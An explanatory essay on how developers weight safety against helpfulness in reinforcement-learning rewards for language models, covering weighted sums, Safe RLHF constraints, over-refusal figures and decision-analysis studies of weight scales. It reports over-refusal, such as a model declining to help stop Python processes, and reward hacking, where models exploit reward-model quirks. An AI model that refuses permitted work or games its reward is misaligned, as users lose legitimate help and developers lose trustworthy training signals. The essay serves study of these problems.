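# How developers should set the weights between safety and helpfulness in AI training rewards

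## What a weight in a training reward does

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to continue a very large body of existing text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system gives each one a score called the reward, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

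Developers want an assistant to be helpful and safe, among other things, so they often compute several scores and combine them into one number, called a composite reward. A weight is the number a developer multiplies a score by before adding it to the others. The weights determine how much helpfulness the developer gives up for safety, and vice versa. Choosing them is partly engineering and partly a judgement about how the model should behave.

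### The training loop

OpenAI's post *Expanding on sycophancy* describes how reward signals train a model. The developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses against the signals, and updates the model towards the higher-rated ones. According to the post, the signals' "relative weighting" shapes the resulting behaviour.

For mathematics or code, a program can check whether the answer is right. Helpfulness and safety have no answer key, so developers train a second network, a reward model, to stand in for a human judge. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, set out the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

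P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score. A lead of one point corresponds to people choosing A about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Only differences count. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would change nothing.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for turning scores into updates, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The update makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. In one experiment, *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) used groups of four responses, with one reward model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. Far larger systems also use reward models for helpfulness and safety. Wang and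 colleagues describe how the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, added them to the rule-based checks used to train it to reason.

The loop needs a brake, because a reward model is only an approximation of what people want and an optimizer will find its mistakes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of models that learn to repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

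objective = average reward − β × KL(current model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how differently two models spread probability over possible responses, and is zero when the models are identical. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less the optimizer can change it to increase reward.

### The weighted sum

With two components, the simplest composite reward is

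R = w_h·h + w_s·s

where h is the helpfulness score of a response, s its safety score, and w_h and w_s are the weights. Suppose response A is more helpful than response B but less safe. A gets the higher reward exactly when

h(A) − h(B) > (w_s / w_h) × (s(B) − s(A))

A scores higher only if its lead in helpfulness exceeds its deficit in safety multiplied by the ratio of the safety weight to the helpfulness weight. Only this ratio affects the ranking, so weights of 1 and 2 rank every pair of responses in the same order as weights of 10 and 20.

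Researchers use this to write the formula with fewer numbers than it has components. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) gives helpfulness a weight of w and harmlessness a weight of 1 − w, so one number covers every ratio. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), which applies weights to the two objectives directly, without a reward model, varies one weight from 0.2 to 0.8 in five steps. This takes the ratio from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold change. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) has a safety reward with four components but three adjustable weights, for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness; the remaining component has a fixed weight of 1.

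The overall size of the weights also matters, because of the drift penalty. Lambert shows that an ideal optimizer would produce a model in which the probability of each response is its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(R/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Doubling both weights doubles R, which changes R/β exactly as halving β would. A developer who raises both weights by the same factor "to make the signal stronger" therefore keeps the trade-off between helpfulness and safety in the ranking, but weakens the drift penalty relative to the reward.

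Whether this happens in practice depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any factor common to both weights. The drift penalty sits outside that division, so doubling both weights has no effect. Some recent recipes have no drift penalty to compare against. Wang and colleagues note that OLMo 3, a fully open American model, and Magistral, from the French company Mistral, both dropped it.

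### The ratio as a price

The ratio of the safety weight to the helpfulness weight, w_s / w_h, is the number of units of helpfulness that make up for one lost unit of safety.

Suppose w_h is 1 and each violation of the developer's safety policy subtracts 5 points from the reward. An update makes the model slightly more likely to answer borderline questions, which raises average helpfulness by 0.05 points per response, or 5 points per hundred responses. One extra violation per hundred responses would cancel that gain. If the update causes only one extra violation per two hundred responses, the reward rises and training pushes the model in that direction. By setting these weights, the developer has accepted that tradeoff, even if no one at the company ever stated it.

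The break-even rate of extra violations is the gain in helpfulness divided by the penalty for each violation. For the same gain of 0.05 points, a developer who would tolerate only one extra violation in 100,000 responses would need to set the penalty at 5,000 points instead of 5.

If the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley-Terry reward model, a lead of 0.05 points means that people would choose the new response over the old one about 51% of the time. Few developers would knowingly accept one violation per hundred responses for so small an improvement, at least if the violations were serious. But a weight of 5 doesn't look reckless by itself, and developers can't tell what it implies until they work out what a point of each score represents.

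*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) does this exercise with real rewards, though for cars and not for language models. It examines ten papers on driving software trained by reinforcement learning, nine of which gave enough detail for the calculation. It compares three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway there, or stays parked. Any sensible person would rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last, but seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked.

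For the others, the researchers calculated an indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same expected reward. This is the break-even calculation again, with crashes as the violations. None of the nine rewards required driving more safely than a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old, on the researchers' rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, and real-world standards are unfair to it.)

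I don't read this as evidence that the teams were careless about crashes, and Knox and colleagues avoid condemning the work. All eight teams that explained how they arrived at their rewards had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained the system, looked at its driving, adjusted the weights, and repeated the process. That procedure never requires anyone to name an acceptable crash rate.

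### Over-refusal

A reasonable objection to penalizing violations very heavily is that, in the driving case, a large enough penalty for collisions can teach a half-trained car never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this, and suggest starting from a better driver, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

A language model can avoid risk by refusing requests. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the developer's own policy allows. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the stock example, "How to kill a python process", which contains the word "kill" but is a routine question about stopping a computer program. Lambert reproduces a similar real exchange from 2023, in which Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to help a user stop the Python processes on a server.

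The invented example shows how a weight can produce this. Suppose a useful answer earns 1 point more than a refusal. If a violation loses 5 points, answering has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a violation is below one in five. With a 50-point penalty, the threshold drops to one in fifty. If the safety reward model wrongly marks 3% of answers to harmless questions containing the word "kill" as violations, training favours answering them under the 5-point penalty but refusing them under the 50-point one.

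Recent models still show this kind of trade-off. Anthropic reported that on cyber-related coding tests, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses legitimate ones more often.

### The Pareto front

Not every model faces a trade-off, however. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 models with publicly available weights (here "weights" means the network's internal parameters, an unfortunate clash of terms). They counted how often each model refused benign prompts and how often it produced unsafe content in answer to toxic ones. Their results for five models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts built to test over-refusal, were these:

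| Model | Benign prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

A Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Among these five models, DeepSeek, Qwen and Falcon form the front. Llama is not on it because Qwen and Falcon each do better on both objectives, and neither is Airavata, which does worse than Llama on both.

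Choosing a weight means choosing a point on the Pareto front. If we multiply the rate of unsafe answers by a weight and add the rate of needless refusals, Qwen has the lowest total for any weight between roughly 1/55 and 54. Only someone who minds an unsafe answer more than about 54 times as much as a needless refusal should pick Falcon. For a model off the front, arguing about the weight is premature, because better data or a better reward model might lower both failure rates at once.

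Across all 21 models, the two failure rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032), so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. The trade-off may still exist, because these models come from different developers with different data and methods, and the comparison does not show what would happen if one developer retrained one model with a different weight. The unsafe-answer figures are also uncertain, since Al Hasan and Biswas used language models as judges and found that two judges differed substantially on what counted as harmful.

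### Constraints

A developer can also decline to set a price. A constraint is a limit that the model must meet, as opposed to a quantity to trade. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the usual version for language models:

maximize average helpfulness, subject to average harm ≤ d

where the developer picks the threshold d. Above the threshold, no gain in helpfulness is large enough to justify the harm. Below it, further reductions in harm earn nothing. The developer still has to choose a number, but it is a number about harm, which people may find easier to discuss than a ratio between two scores. The limit applies to the average, so it does not rule out any particular terrible response.

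*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) objects to weighted sums because a high score on one component can hide a severe violation on another, and it calls for hard constraints wherever a priority is meant to be absolute. Adding scores does have this effect. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the developer regards the priority as absolute, and I suspect that for most borderline requests the developer does not.

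### Three places for the trade-off to go wrong

When a model refuses too much, or too little, the weight is only one suspect.

The developer may have wanted that behaviour. Anthropic said it chose a wider safety margin for its model Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and that its safeguards would still block some benign uses. Those safeguards are separate classifiers, not reward weights, but the choice is of the same kind. Someone who dislikes the result disagrees with Anthropic about which trade-off to make, and a better training method would not settle that disagreement.

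The formula may instead fail to express what the developer wanted, as with the driving rewards that scored crashing higher than staying parked. In that case, better training makes the behavior worse because it optimizes more effectively for the wrong target.

Even if the formula is right, training may not produce the intended behavior. Lambert points out that finished models don't always match their developers' goals, and that the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, contributed to the notorious refusals of 2023. Reward models add their own errors. In a 2022 experiment at Anthropic, researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model against one of them. The language model's scores on both reward models rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, gains on the one used for training stopped carrying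 over to the other.

Comparing the reward a model earned with how it behaves helps to tell a bad formula from bad training. If the model behaves badly, a high reward suggests a problem with the formula, and a low reward suggests a problem with the training. This check requires developers to report the reward. Knox and colleagues examined eight driving papers on this point and found that three reported it.

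## The Safe RLHF experiment: fixed weights against an adjustable one

If developers find their weights by trial and error, they could let the training software do the trying. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, tested this at Peking University. They trained a small language model with seven different fixed weights on harm, and compared the results with a weight that moved during training according to how harmful the model's answers were. The moving weight did better. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

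The comparison is worth taking apart, because in theory a fixed weight can reach the same outcome as the moving one.

### Separate labels for help and harm

An annotator who picks the better response overall has to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for helpfulness, and the reward model learns some blend of the annotators' individual tradeoffs. Dai and colleagues instead had annotators mark each answer safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

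The researchers trained a reward model, R, on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, C, on the harmlessness rankings. C gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Scores from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model have no fixed zero, so requiring "average harm below zero" would be meaningless. The researchers therefore also trained C on the safe and unsafe labels, pushing unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. As a rough probability, a cost of 0 means a 50% chance that an annotator would call the answer unsafe, and a cost of −3 means about a 5% chance.

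The researchers ran the whole process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that was weak even for 2023. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model's ratings in human comparisons imply that it would beat Alpaca about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

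### Seven fixed weights

For the fixed-weight runs, the composite reward was

R − ν·C

where ν is the ratio of the safety weight to the helpfulness weight. Dai and colleagues tried ν = 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with Alpaca's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

With fixed weights of 0.01 and 0.5, the model became more helpful but less harmless, and the opposite happened at 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but the model still improved less than it did with the adjustable weight.

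The sweep covers a ten-thousandfold range, but most of that range is far from the values of interest, and only two settings fall between 0.5 and 5. The sweep is good evidence that a badly chosen weight does damage, but weaker evidence about the best weight a developer could have found with a more thorough search.

### A weight that moves

Safe RLHF replaces the choice of ν with a constraint: maximize average R, subject to average C ≤ d. The software enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which does the same job as ν but changes as training goes on:

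1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. The software updates a running average of the cost and subtracts the limit d. Call the result the excess.
3. It adds α × λ × excess to the logarithm of λ, where α is a small step size. A positive excess raises λ and a negative one lowers it.
4. It trains the model on (R − λC)/(1 + λ) and goes back to the first step.

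In the later rounds α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. If λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, two units over the limit, the logarithm of λ rises by 0.08, which takes λ to about 1.08. If the average cost were −5, λ would drop from 1 to about 0.92.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the whole reward from growing relative to the drift penalty as λ rises, so only the balance between helpfulness and harm changes.

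### The multiplier as a price

Let H(d) be the highest average helpfulness that a model can reach with its average cost at or below d. At the optimum,

λ = H′(d)

so λ is the slope of H at the limit, and tightening the limit by one small unit loses about λ units of helpfulness. To see why, note that training with a given λ looks for the average cost c that makes H(c) − λc as large as possible. If the slope of H were steeper than λ, accepting a little more harm would raise the total. If it were shallower, cutting harm would. The search stops where the two are equal.

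In an invented example, the best attainable helpfulness is 5.0 points with a limit of 0, 4.4 with a limit of −3, and 2.6 with a limit of −6. Tightening the limit from 0 to −3 lowers helpfulness by an average of 0.2 points per unit, and tightening it from −3 to −6 lowers it by an average of 0.6, so with a limit of −3, λ should settle between 0.2 and 0.6. If it settles at 0.4, tightening the limit by one more unit would lower helpfulness by about 0.4 points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.4 points means that people prefer the more helpful answer about 60% of the time. The developer can then decide whether the extra safety is worth that loss. If λ falls to zero, a slightly tighter limit would not reduce helpfulness.

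A developer who fixes the weight on safety decides how much helpfulness to give up for each unit of safety, then finds out how much harm results. If the developer fixes a limit on harm instead, that tradeoff rate becomes known only after training. Both methods can pick out the same points on the Pareto front as long as each further unit of safety requires giving up more helpfulness than the last.

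*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) computes the best λ first, then trains the model once with λ fixed at that value. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also reduces the problem to finding one number, but applies it as the model generates text, without retraining.

None of the seven fixed weights matched Safe RLHF, and the experiment can't separate two possible explanations. One is that the right value lay between the weights tested. The other is that the best weight changes during training. A model that gives harmful answers half the time may need a strong push toward safety at first and a gentler one later, but a fixed weight applies the same push throughout. A run with ν fixed at the value where λ settled would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

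The theory also assumes that training finds the best model for each λ. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that training a real neural network may not find it. The model and λ can also keep changing in response to each other. Standard guarantees for this kind of method cover the average over training steps, but the developer releases a single model, usually the last. Anyone who wants to interpret λ as the rate at which helpfulness is traded for safety should check that it has stopped changing.

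### Someone still chooses the limit

Dai and colleagues set the limit by hand, at 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, so they made the value judgement in choosing the limit rather than the weight.

To an outsider, "average cost below −3" isn't much easier to interpret than "a weight of 2", because each cost model may use a different scale.

The average also depends on the prompts. In the conference version of the paper (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), each round used roughly 5,000 prompts, of which 27% to 30% were unrelated to safety. Adding more harmless prompts would lower the average cost without changing any of the answers. A developer who states a limit therefore also needs to state the prompt mix.

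Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) use a plainer unit in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They score each attempt as a violation or not, so a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1% of attempts may break the rule. People can discuss that number without knowing anything about reward models. But a trivial violation counts the same as a terrible one unless the developer sets separate limits for different kinds of violation.

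Training an agent under a limit on violations can raise its violation rate towards that limit. In a toy experiment by Girgis and colleagues, a simulated agent had to cross a grid while stepping on lava in no more than 1% of cases. As λ adjusted, the violation rate climbed towards 1%, because the agent could reach its goal more often by stepping on lava as often as the limit allowed. This meets the developer's requirement, but it would be a poor outcome for a developer who saw 1% as the worst tolerable case and hoped for less.

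### Safe answers that offset dangerous ones

Dai and colleagues first stated a stricter condition, that every response should have a cost of zero or less. They relaxed it to a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a rule on every possible response. This has a serious side effect, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of +5, the average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though one of its two answers is unsafe.

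Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already under the limit, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training against the average limit did not make it safer, because λ rises only when the average cost exceeds the limit.

Their remedy is to replace C with max(C, 0), so that an answer earns nothing for being safer than safe. The software sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, and applies the harm penalty only to the unsafe ones. The comparison with Safe RLHF came out as follows:

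| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
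| Llama-3.2-3B | Rectified | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Alpaca rows give the clearest comparison because the two methods have similar average costs. Safe RLHF lowered the average to −12.50, far below zero, but more than 9% of its answers were still unsafe. The rectified method produced fewer than half as many unsafe answers. On Llama the two averages are far apart, so some of the gain there may come from stronger pressure against harm in general. GPT-4 gave lower safety rates throughout, but on a different set of prompts. Its column is the more independent check, since the cost model used for the other safety column was also used in training.

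In the rectified method, λ no longer measures how much reward the model would gain from a slightly looser safety limit. It adds up past violations, so it can only rise, up to a ceiling the developer sets. If unsafe answers persist long enough for λ to reach that ceiling, the reward becomes R − λ_max·max(C, 0), which is again a fixed weight but applies only to answers with C > 0.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) deliberately return to a fixed weight. They subtract a penalty of λ·max(average C − d, 0), which applies only when the average exceeds the limit d. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, breaking the limit can gain at most R_max, so any λ of at least R_max/ε keeps the excess within ε. For rewards up to 20 and a tolerance of 0.1, that means a weight of at least 200. In their experiments, they tried several moderate values instead of using the formula,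 and kept one that balanced helpfulness and safety. The limit still applies to the average, so safe answers can offset dangerous ones.

Pandit and colleagues' criticism of the original cost model is more damaging. One answer told a novelist that picking a lock takes a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith, and the cost model scored it as unsafe. Out of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the cost model rated only 94 as safe, while human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. Dai and colleagues had measured about 86% accuracy for their final cost model on their own data, so the gap probably reflects the new prompts, which included many harmless requests with alarming vocabulary. When a cost model scores too many harmless answers as harmful, λ keeps rising until the language model learns to avoid that vocabulary and refuses too often. Human judges preferred the new system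 to Safe RLHF on both harmlessness (a win rate of 59%) and helpfulness (54%), but Pandit and colleagues had changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

### How sure is the limit?

Even a limit on the average cost may not hold, because the software estimates that average from a sample of answers, and a lucky sample can make an unsafe model look acceptable. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this in two steps. During training, they apply the limit to the average cost plus a safety margin that grows with the spread of the costs. They then test the finished model on prompts set aside for this, and accept it only if the upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and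 the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose 4,000 held-out answers have an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 8, and the limit is zero. The 90% upper bound is −0.1 + 1.28 × 8/√4000, or about +0.06, so the model fails even though its measured average is below the limit. With a measured average of −0.3, it would pass.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the procedure never returned a model that broke the limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure, so this is decent support for the guarantee. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials never showed the test rejecting a bad model.

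A second experiment, on Llama-3.2-3B, used limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. In a single run of each method, Safe RLHF met the first three limits and missed the last two, while the high-confidence version met all five. The extra caution didn't make the model less helpful. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts for helpfulness, it preferred the high-confidence version's on 55 and Safe RLHF's on 30, with 15 ties.

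The "high-confidence safety" guarantee covers only the average score from the cost model, on prompts like those in the test, and it weakens once users find new ways to phrase harmful requests. It also covers only the finished model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tries to enforce the limit during training as well, including for the temporarily altered models whose answers people rate. This is difficult because the software has to estimate from human safety judgements how close each model is to the limit, and errors in that estimate matter more the closer the model gets.

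### Constraints on the worst answers

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) constrain the whole distribution of harm scores. They rank a model's answers from least to most harmful, do the same for the model they started from, and require the new model's scores to be lower by a set total. The developer chooses how much each part of the ranking counts. Equal weighting comes close to the old limit on the average. Putting all the weight on the worst few per cent of answers targets the rare, very harmful ones that an average can hide.

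On a model with three billion parameters, Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93% of the time, and the researchers' seven weightings ranged from 88% to 97%. The safest weighting counted only the worst answers and lost some helpfulness. Three others reached 96% with helpfulness about equal to Safe RLHF's. However, the guarantee has a gap, because the required total counts the parts of the line-up that improve and leaves out any that get worse. The guarantee is firm only if nothing gets worse, which the researchers expect towards the end of training but don't enforce. Developers must also set both a number and a curve for this method, instead of the single number they set for Safe RLHF.

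The experiment closest to a rerun of the 2023 comparison is about driving. Girgis and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path, with limits requiring 99% compliance on each of three rules: cause no collisions, stay on the drivable area, and go the right way. They compared this method with training on fixed weights, including a set they had tuned by looking at the starting model's mistakes. That set put 80% of the total weight on staying within the drivable area, where the starting model was weakest.

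On recorded real-world scenes, the starting model stayed within the drivable area 78.9% of the time. This fell to 76.5% with the tuned weights and rose to 92.8% with the adjustable ones. The overall driving score was 0.774 with adjustable weights and 0.623 with the tuned ones. The adjustable weights led to safer driving but less progress along the route, which scored 0.796 against 0.890. None of the three rules reached 99% on these scenes, although the best came within a tenth of a percentage point.

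## Experiments on range: why a weight needs a stated scale

Dai and colleagues tested fixed weights on harm from 0.01 to 100, but another team couldn't simply copy the best one. If that team's cost model gave scores twice as spread out, a weight of 1 would have the effect that a weight of 2 had in the original experiment.

Decision analysts help people choose between options such as apartments or sites for a gas plant. Their standard tool is the same weighted sum, so they face the same problem. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether people adjust their weights to the scale, and most people adjust them too little or not at all.

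### The range principle

In multiattribute value theory, the components of the sum are called attributes, and analysts often score the worst available option on each attribute 0 and the best 100. The value of a point then depends on the range, which is the distance between the worst and best options.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, illustrate this with apartments. Suppose you value a rent cut from $300 to $280 exactly as much as a commute cut from 15 miles to 5. The $20 covers 10 points on the rent scale, and the 10 miles cover 50 points on the distance scale, so rent needs five times the weight of distance for the two cuts to count equally. If the apartments all lay between 5 and 15 miles away, the same 10 miles would cover all 100 points, and rent would need ten times the weight. Your preferences would be the same,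 but distance would have half the range, so its weight relative to rent would have to halve.

If value rises in a straight line with the attribute, and the range changes from R to r, the corrected weight is proportional to w × r/R. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1 again:

w_i′ = w_i(r_i/R_i) / Σ_j w_j(r_j/R_j)

A given difference covers R/r times as many points on the new scale as on the old one, and multiplying the weight by r/R cancels this. If value doesn't rise in a straight line, the factor is instead the share of the old scale's points that the new range covers.

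### Testing whether people adjust

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked 24 psychology students to weight six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a liquefied natural gas plant. The students then repeated the task with a different range on one attribute. The number of break-ins per year, for example, ran from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. The instructions told them to take ranges into account. Twenty students followed the instructions well enough for their answers to be analysed, which gave 40 revised weights. Only 19 of these moved in the right direction, and one was correct.

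The required changes were mostly small, so ordinary inconsistency between two answers could have hidden some real adjustment. A second experiment, with 69 students, therefore made the change very obvious. Three cars differed in fuel economy (10, 20 or 30 miles per gallon) and heaviness, and the weight on fuel economy was twice the weight on heaviness. Then an imaginary invention doubled every car's mileage, which should have changed the ratio of the weights from 2:1 to 4:1. Of the 34 students who were free to leave the weights alone, 24 did so, and five gave exactly the right answer. The other 35 were told that the weights should change. Thirteen of them gave weights that didn't add up to 1, and 14 moved the weights in the wrong direction.

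The students may deserve more credit. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. Someone thinking about fuel bills would be right to halve the weight. The official answer follows only if every extra mile per gallon has the same value, as the experimenters' scores implied. Anyone who uses r/R as a shortcut needs to check that assumption first.

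Von Nitzsch and Weber introduced a way to measure the failure in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). Their range sensitivity index compares how far people moved a weight with how far they should have moved it:

index = (new odds − old odds) / (correct odds − old odds)

where the odds of a weight w are w/(1 − w). No adjustment gives 0 and the correct adjustment gives 1. In the car problem, the odds on fuel economy should rise from 2 to 4, so a student who stopped at 2.5 would score 0.25.

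*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that the index in the 1993 experiments ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Von Nitzsch and Weber found a larger bias when they asked people directly for the ratio between weights than when they inferred the weights by regression from people's judgements.

The wording of the question matters a good deal. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments with three methods:

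| Method | What people judge | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | How important each attribute is | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | How much it matters to move each attribute from its worst to its best value | 0.62 |
| Trade-off | How much of one attribute they would give up for a gain in another | 0.63–0.78 |

The index values for Fischer's study come from Monat. Fischer's explanation is that people respond to the range when the task makes them compare differences in value across attributes. But the trade-off method had its own bias, giving more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did.

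In *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, Lin (2013) also tested the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare attributes two at a time. Lin used a "bottom-up" version, which has people judge the options before the attributes, hoping this would make them notice the ranges. It didn't help much, as the resulting weights, like direct ratio weights, were still significantly less sensitive to range than swing and trade-off weights. Fischer's explanation predicts this result.

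None of these people were setting rewards for a language model, and one older result suggests that reward scores might be a special case. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron (1991), five of which found no sensitivity to range. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants couldn't connect to anything they knew. A reward model's raw score is also hard to connect to anything familiar, so a developer who sees its range may well account for it when setting weights. But a developer who hears only the words "safety" and "helpfulness" is in the same position as Fischer's direct-importance group.

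### A range people already have in mind

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt defended their students' answers. They argued that people can rank attributes by importance without being shown any options, which suggests that they already have a plausible set of options in mind. If so, removing a few apartments from a list gives them no reason to change their answers, and only a drastic change in the world would. On this view, analysts should keep the importance judgements and fit the scales to the range of plausible options instead of the range of available ones.

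The 1993 study counts against this, because the weights that von Nitzsch and Weber elicited over an "intuitive range" were no better than those elicited over other ranges. Monat replies that they never asked people to name the best and worst values they could imagine, so the intuitive ranges were just ranges of the options at hand. Even if that's right, it shows only that the 1993 study didn't test the defence. Monat concedes that nobody has yet shown that these implicit ranges exist.

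Monat proposes making the range explicit and keeping it fixed. A local scale runs from the worst to the best of the current options, while a global scale runs from a value the person would call terrible to one they would call excellent, even if no current option reaches either.

An invented car purchase shows the difference between local and global scales. An Accord costs $16,100, a Saturn $16,000 and a Cavalier $15,900. The Accord is clearly the best car apart from its price, but price has a weight of 0.7. Local scales stretch the $200 between the cars over the full 10 points, so the Cavalier wins by 7.0 to 3.0 (the article misprints the Accord's total as 0.3). If the buyer would call $12,000 excellent and $20,000 terrible, the $200 covers only a fortieth of that range. With weights fully corrected for this, the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With partly corrected weights, at an index of 0.62,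 about what swing weighting achieved in Fischer's study, the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94. On global scales, the three prices score 4.875, 5 and 5.125, and the Accord wins without any adjustment to the weights.

Mathematically, a global scale with fixed weights and a local scale with fully corrected weights give the same ranking. The proposal relies on people being better at naming endpoints than at adjusting weights. Monat tested this on 42 students and staff, using similar cars that cost about $23,000. With global scales, everyone's answers ranked the Accord first and the Saturn above the Cavalier. With local scales and swing weights, 41 of the 42 still put the Accord first, but six put the Cavalier above the Saturn. The results of the two methods differed more in a similar test with televisions, and hardly at all in one with electric guitars.

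This is moderate support at best. Monat chose problems in which a heavily weighted attribute barely differed between options, which is where local scales do worst. The Cavalier was also $100 cheaper than the Saturn, so preferring the Cavalier isn't obviously a mistake. People's endpoints also varied widely, with the "very poor" price for an ordinary family car ranging from $22,000 to $60,000. For someone who calls $18,000 excellent, moving the "very poor" price from $31,000 to $60,000 cuts the value of each dollar by more than two thirds, even though the stated weight on price is the same.

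A weight has to match the scale it multiplies. For a global scale, the most direct way to get a matching weight is to ask how much it matters to go from the fixed worst value to the fixed best value, which is how swing weighting works. An importance weight fits the scale only if the person happened to be imagining the same endpoints. Monat also doubts that anyone should use swing weights with global scales, because that seems to account for the range twice, but this objection looks mistaken given that the weight and the scale need to cover the same range.

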